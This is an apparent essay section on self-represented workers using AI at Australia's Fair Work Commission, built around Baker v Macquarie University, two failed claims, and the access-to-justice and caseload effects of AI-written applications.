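Evidence from outside the Commission gives the AI explanation some support. *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase*, published by The Next Web, reports similar patterns at New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority. Neither body has the Commission's paid agents or its *Milford* problem, though each may have had local reasons for growth. HFW also reports a sharp rise in employment cases in the federal courts, but this is not independent evidence, because many of those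 cases start in the Commission.

### Data that could separate the causes

Since 20 October 2026, the Commission has asked about AI on its forms for individual claims. The answers should show how many applicants admit using it, and whether those applicants' claims are more likely to fail for being late or because the worker is ineligible. But the data won't cover earlier claims, and some answers will be wrong.

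Researchers could fill part of that gap by taking random samples of applications from each year since 2021 and estimating how many used AI. If the number written without AI stayed near 30,000 a year and the AI-assisted applications were additional, AI probably brought in new claimants. If the number written without AI fell as the AI-assisted number rose, many people had changed how they wrote their forms. The estimates would be imperfect, because good editing hides AI use.

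The Commission could also ask applicants how they first learned that they could claim, and whether they would have applied without AI. People are not very reliable judges of what they would have done, but someone who first heard of the Commission from ChatGPT could probably give a useful answer.

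## Can AI help a person without a lawyer to win?

AI can help a person without a lawyer to win. It probably helped Gregory Baker, who won a case in the Fair Work Commission in August 2026 for permanent part-time work at Macquarie University. But he had a sound claim, a narrow legal question and unusual skill with AI. Two other workers who used AI in the same tribunal that year lost.

### *Baker v Macquarie University*

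Mr Baker had taught computing at the Sydney university as a casual employee since 2023. In October 2025 ChatGPT suggested he could move to a part-time role, which would let him apply for research grants, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Academic credits AI agents with assist in historic Fair Work Commission victory*. Under laws passed in 2024, casual employees can notify their employer if they believe they no longer fit the legal definition of a casual. Mr Baker did this in November, but the university did not accept it. He took the dispute to the Commission in December, and it went to arbitration on 12 May, according to Monash Lens' *An ‘AI legal team’ has won its first case*. Commissioner Crawford's decision came out on 12 August.

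The ruling was the first on the new laws. Mr Baker told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that ChatGPT had urged him to go ahead but had not mentioned that nobody had yet won such a case.

Mr Baker used Claude and ChatGPT Pro, which cost him US$200 (about $280) a month. He uploaded emails, conversations and meeting records. He also set up AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, to look up every citation and check their own work. The university had an experienced employment barrister and a lawyer from an employers' association. When the university filed a late submission on the eve of the hearing, he had the AI critique its arguments, which he says took less than two hours. Nearly all of these details come from interviews he gave. He develops uses for AI, so he is not a neutral judge of how well the software did.

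#### What the Commission decided

Employment is casual only if there is no "firm advance commitment to continuing and indefinite work". Mr Baker's fairly standard casual contract gave him no such commitment. He argued that a commitment can also come from a shared understanding, which the Commission can infer from how the two sides behave.

Commissioner Crawford agreed. *Landmark AI victory in Fair Work Commission* (McNamara, 2026) reports the Commissioner's finding that the university was not entirely free to withhold the work, and Mr Baker was not entirely free to refuse it, because students depended on their lecturer. The work was also regular and likely to continue. The Commissioner concluded that it resembled "recurring fixed-term periods of part-time employment, rather than genuine casual employment".

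The university also argued that its enterprise agreement, which sets staff pay and conditions, required permanent academics to do research, and Mr Baker only taught. The Commissioner rejected this argument, relying on *Paper Australia v May*, in which a Full Bench of the Commission had held that an enterprise agreement cannot limit a worker's right to request flexible work under the National Employment Standards, the legal minimum conditions. He held that the same reasoning protected the right to stop being a casual. The law firm Lander & Rogers, in *Enterprise agreement classifications cannot constrain NES rights, Fair Work Commission confirms*, considers that the result largely followed from established authority once he had framed the question this way.

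Mr Baker won 180 hours of work a year, according to Future Campus' *Teaching-Only Staff On Cards* (2026). That averages about three and a half hours a week.

Macquarie said in August that it was considering an appeal. An appeal within the Commission is normally due within 21 days, although the Commission can allow more time. On 23 September, Times Higher Education's *Casual conversion ruling puts universities in a quandary* (2026) was still discussing what the ruling would mean for universities, and no appeal has become public since.

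#### How much of the win was due to AI?

*Hasta la vista, confidentiality* (Silvapulle, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that the outcome of Mr Baker's case depended on the evidence and not on the material he produced with AI. Most cases depend on the evidence, including those that lawyers win, but somebody still has to work out which facts matter and answer the other side's best point. Mr Baker, who had no legal training, says that AI did much of that work.

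AI probably helped him most before any of this, when he learned from ChatGPT that the right existed. He says the case "would never have happened" without AI, which is easy to believe.

The Australian Financial Review called his win the first known success by a self-represented person using AI. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a success, because Ms Costaras had won her appeal in 2025 after reading out an AI-assisted script, although the script did not help her win.

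### Two claims that failed

The payments company Nuvei dismissed Jason Riley from his sales job in June 2025, after he became ill and was away from work for more than sixteen months. He claimed unfair dismissal, without a lawyer. HRD's *AI legal tool invents fake precedents in unfair dismissal claim* reports that he told the Commission he had help from a "legally trained" AI model.

Commissioner Redford found in January 2026 that some of Mr Riley's authorities "may have been AI hallucinations", though HRD's headline is more definite. The Commissioner also called Mr Riley's presentation "competent and professional", so AI may have helped him present his case even if it also gave him false authorities.

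He lost because of the medical evidence. Every certificate he gave Nuvei showed he could not work, and none gave a date when he might return. At a meeting three days before his dismissal, he said he was doing much better but did not say he was ready to come back. He argued that Nuvei should have looked for more medical information, perhaps through an independent examination. The Commissioner thought the company had given him enough chances to provide it himself.

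Ms Buschman's claim failed because the Fair Work Act did not cover someone engaged by Upwork. She had certified that she had checked the AI's work, but she had read only its extracts from past cases. As a result, Deputy President Dobson wrote in a passage that Swaab quotes, she brought "a case that should not have been brought" and caused unnecessary cost to the tribunal and the other side.

Extracts are a poor substitute for the full judgment. A paragraph that lists the signs of an employment relationship may look helpful to a worker, but it may come from a case about people with very different working arrangements, or from one that the worker lost. Ms Buschman needed to know whether those cases were relevant to someone who found work through an overseas platform.

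### Why did Mr Baker do better?

Mr Baker probably succeeded mainly because he had a good claim. If Mr Riley had used Mr Baker's software, his citations would have been real, but his medical certificates would have been the same. He needed a letter from a doctor saying when he could return to work. He could have learned this from a chatbot in June 2025, when Nuvei warned that it might dismiss him, which might have helped him more than any legal argument six months later.

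Checking could not have made the Fair Work Act apply to Ms Buschman, but if she had read the cases in full, or asked the AI for the strongest argument against her, she might have discovered the problem before she filed. The Commission now requires a checking statement, and her certificate suggests that some people will sign it in good faith without understanding what checking involves.

Monash Lens stresses that Mr Baker confined his argument mainly to his teaching in one unit, while many AI users make every argument they can find. Narrow arguments are easier to check and easier for a tribunal to follow. But this does not clearly distinguish him from Mr Riley, whose argument was also fairly simple.

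His skill is harder to assess. Rachel Drew, a partner at the law firm Thomsons, told McNamara that AI can produce excellent legal results "but only in expert hands". But Mr Baker's expertise was in computing, not law. He knew that a model can invent a case, and he knew how to make it check its output for mistakes. People can learn in a minute that models invent cases, and can do much of the checking themselves by opening and reading each case. They may find it harder to see that a chatbot has misunderstood their problem, and someone who knows neither law nor AI has little chance of noticing.

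Mr Baker expects skill to matter less as the tools improve. He says that ChatGPT needed a lot of help at first but got better quickly with new versions, and he predicts that everyone will have an AI agent as capable as his by August 2031. He may well be right about the citations, but it is less certain that the tools will become good at producing the questions that reveal a hopeless case. Recent models still did this poorly in the experiments described earlier.

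Three cases cannot prove much about whether AI helps a person without a lawyer to win. They involved different laws, facts, tools and decision-makers, and nobody knows how any of them would have gone without AI. They are not typical either. Newspapers covered Mr Baker because his win was unusual, and the Commission mentioned AI in the other two decisions because it had caused trouble.

A win in the Commission is also weak evidence of what would happen in court, because Mr Baker never had to draft a pleading like the one that defeated Mr Barron.

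### The argument from access to justice

Monash Lens says that most Australians are in the "missing middle", who cannot get legal aid or afford a private lawyer. When they have a legal problem, they can use AI, rely on what they can find for themselves, or give up.

Mr Baker's case is a good example even though he may not have been poor. Eight months of ChatGPT Pro, from October to May, would have cost about $2,240, the price of only a few hours of a lawyer's time. Each side in the Commission usually pays its own costs, so he could not have expected to recover a lawyer's fees by winning. Hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to fight a university and its barrister over three and a half hours of work a week. Many employment rights are worth too little to justify hiring a lawyer, and employers can ignore them fairly safely if nobody enforces them.

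The benefit can extend beyond the person who sues. Before August 2026, no casual worker could be sure how the Commission would apply the 2024 laws, and Mr Baker settled part of that question for others at his own expense. Future Campus cites an estimate by Gwilym Croucher and Liz Baré that casual teachers do 27% of the IT teaching at a sample of Australian universities. The ruling won't help all of them, because it does not require universities to convert every casual who mainly teaches, as Lander & Rogers points out. It may not help casuals as a group either. Times Higher Education reports a warning that universities might respond by constantly hiring new casuals.

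AI can also tell people about a right before they lose it. If Mr Deysel had asked a chatbot in his first week out of work, and it had told him about the 21-day limit, he could at least have applied in time. Justice Hatcher, who blames AI for most of the Commission's extra work, has accepted that access to justice improves when AI tells a dismissed worker about the Commission and its deadline within minutes.

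People working in a second language may have the most to gain. They have to understand the other side's letters and the judge's orders as well as write their own documents. In *Ba*, Judge Symons acknowledged AI's appeal to such litigants. She also called the benefits of responsible AI use for efficiency and access to justice a "cornerstone" of her court's practice direction. Unfortunately, Mr Ba apparently used AI to make a list of evidence. A chatbot could have explained the order of 17 June in his first language, including what would happen if he missed the deadline.

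The Commission has moved in the same direction. It received 28 submissions on its draft guidance, and according to HRD the final version encourages responsible and effective use of AI instead of only warning against it. The guidance includes practical advice on writing prompts. This approach seems wise, because so many applicants were already using AI that telling them not to would probably have made them hide it.

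### The costs, and who pays them

The burden of AI-written claims falls first on the other side. Bartier Perry's *Rise of AI “slop” Fair Work claims* describes claims that look coherent but consist largely of "superficial padding obscuring an otherwise weak claim". The complaint is reasonable, although Bartier Perry writes for employers, who have an obvious interest in fewer claims. A chatbot can write twenty pages in a minute, and the employer's lawyer, or a café owner without a lawyer, still has to read them.

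Weak claims also hurt other workers. Justice Hatcher says the Commission now finds it harder to identify and dispose of weak cases quickly, which leaves it with less capacity for good ones, iTnews reports. This is the strongest objection to the access-to-justice argument for AI, because it also rests on access to justice. If ten people with hopeless claims join the queue, a worker with a good claim waits longer and may accept a poor settlement because she needs the money now.

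People who rely on AI can also harm their own cases. A person who believes a chatbot's estimate of $40,000 may refuse a fair offer of $8,000, then lose at the hearing. Mr Khan ended up paying some of his former employer's costs. Michael Byrnes, the Swaab lawyer, argues that workers who rely on AI as an expert adviser are victims of "hype merchants". His description fits Ms Buschman's case better than Mr Baker's.

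Privacy is a less obvious risk. Silvapulle and colleagues use *Baker* to introduce an article about AI use that breaches duties of confidentiality at work. Mr Baker gave his AI tools emails and records of meetings, which must have contained information about other people. Nobody has reported a finding that he did anything wrong. But a worker who copies his method with a public chatbot could now break the Commission's rule against sharing personal information about others in the case, and perhaps a duty to the employer. Even if the worker deletes the conversation, the information may remain in a training database, the Commission warned in a passage of its draft guidance quoted by HR Leader.

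Defenders of AI can reasonably argue that a rise in claims is partly a sign of better access to justice. AI lowers what Wolters Kluwer, summarising Pivot's study, calls "administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers". These barriers never separated good claims from bad ones very well, because they kept out people who were exhausted, frightened or bad at forms, some of whom had a strong case. If good claims overwhelm a tribunal, it should get more staff rather than discourage people from claiming.

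This reply works only for good claims, and nobody knows how many of the extra claims are good. Pivot also found that AI makes it easier to pursue claims that are badly supported or based on a misunderstanding. Mr Baker himself calls this "a really fraught problem" and says he does not know the solution. He expects the silly mistakes to disappear within a few years but the caseload to remain, because people will then be using AI to identify real faults in how institutions behave.

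Monash Lens argues that few people have both enough legal ability and a problem that suits AI. Mr Baker had a $280 subscription, while most of the AI users in Pivot's survey relied on free versions. If AI mostly helps confident people with computing skills, it could widen the gap between them and everyone else in the missing middle. But the system already favours people who can pay for lawyers, and a chatbot subscription costs much less than a lawyer.

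Limiting AI to people who can afford a lawyer to supervise it would make this worse. It would be better to push users towards the habits that helped Mr Baker, and to tell people early and plainly when their claim cannot succeed.

### Do ordinary users do better with AI?

Pivot's study cannot establish whether AI helps people win, although it has the best Australian data on ordinary users. The Fair Work Commission (2026) said in a privacy notice that it would use its case records to find applicants, send them all the same survey link and not connect their answers to their identities. This was a sensible way to get honest answers about AI, but it means that Pivot could not use the case files to check whether AI users won more often, settled for more or withdrew sooner.

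Even with those records, simply comparing litigants who used AI with those who didn't could mislead. Confident people with good evidence may be more likely to use AI well, and would have done better without it too. People with weak claims may turn to AI because no lawyer will take their case, which would make AI look worse than it is.

A randomised trial would give a much better answer. The Commission could offer half of a group of willing applicants a well-designed AI tool and give the other half its usual written information, then compare how their claims turned out. The trial should count other benefits as well as wins. A tool would have helped Ms Buschman by persuading her to drop her claim in the first week, and Mr Riley by telling him to see his doctor before the meeting with Nuvei.
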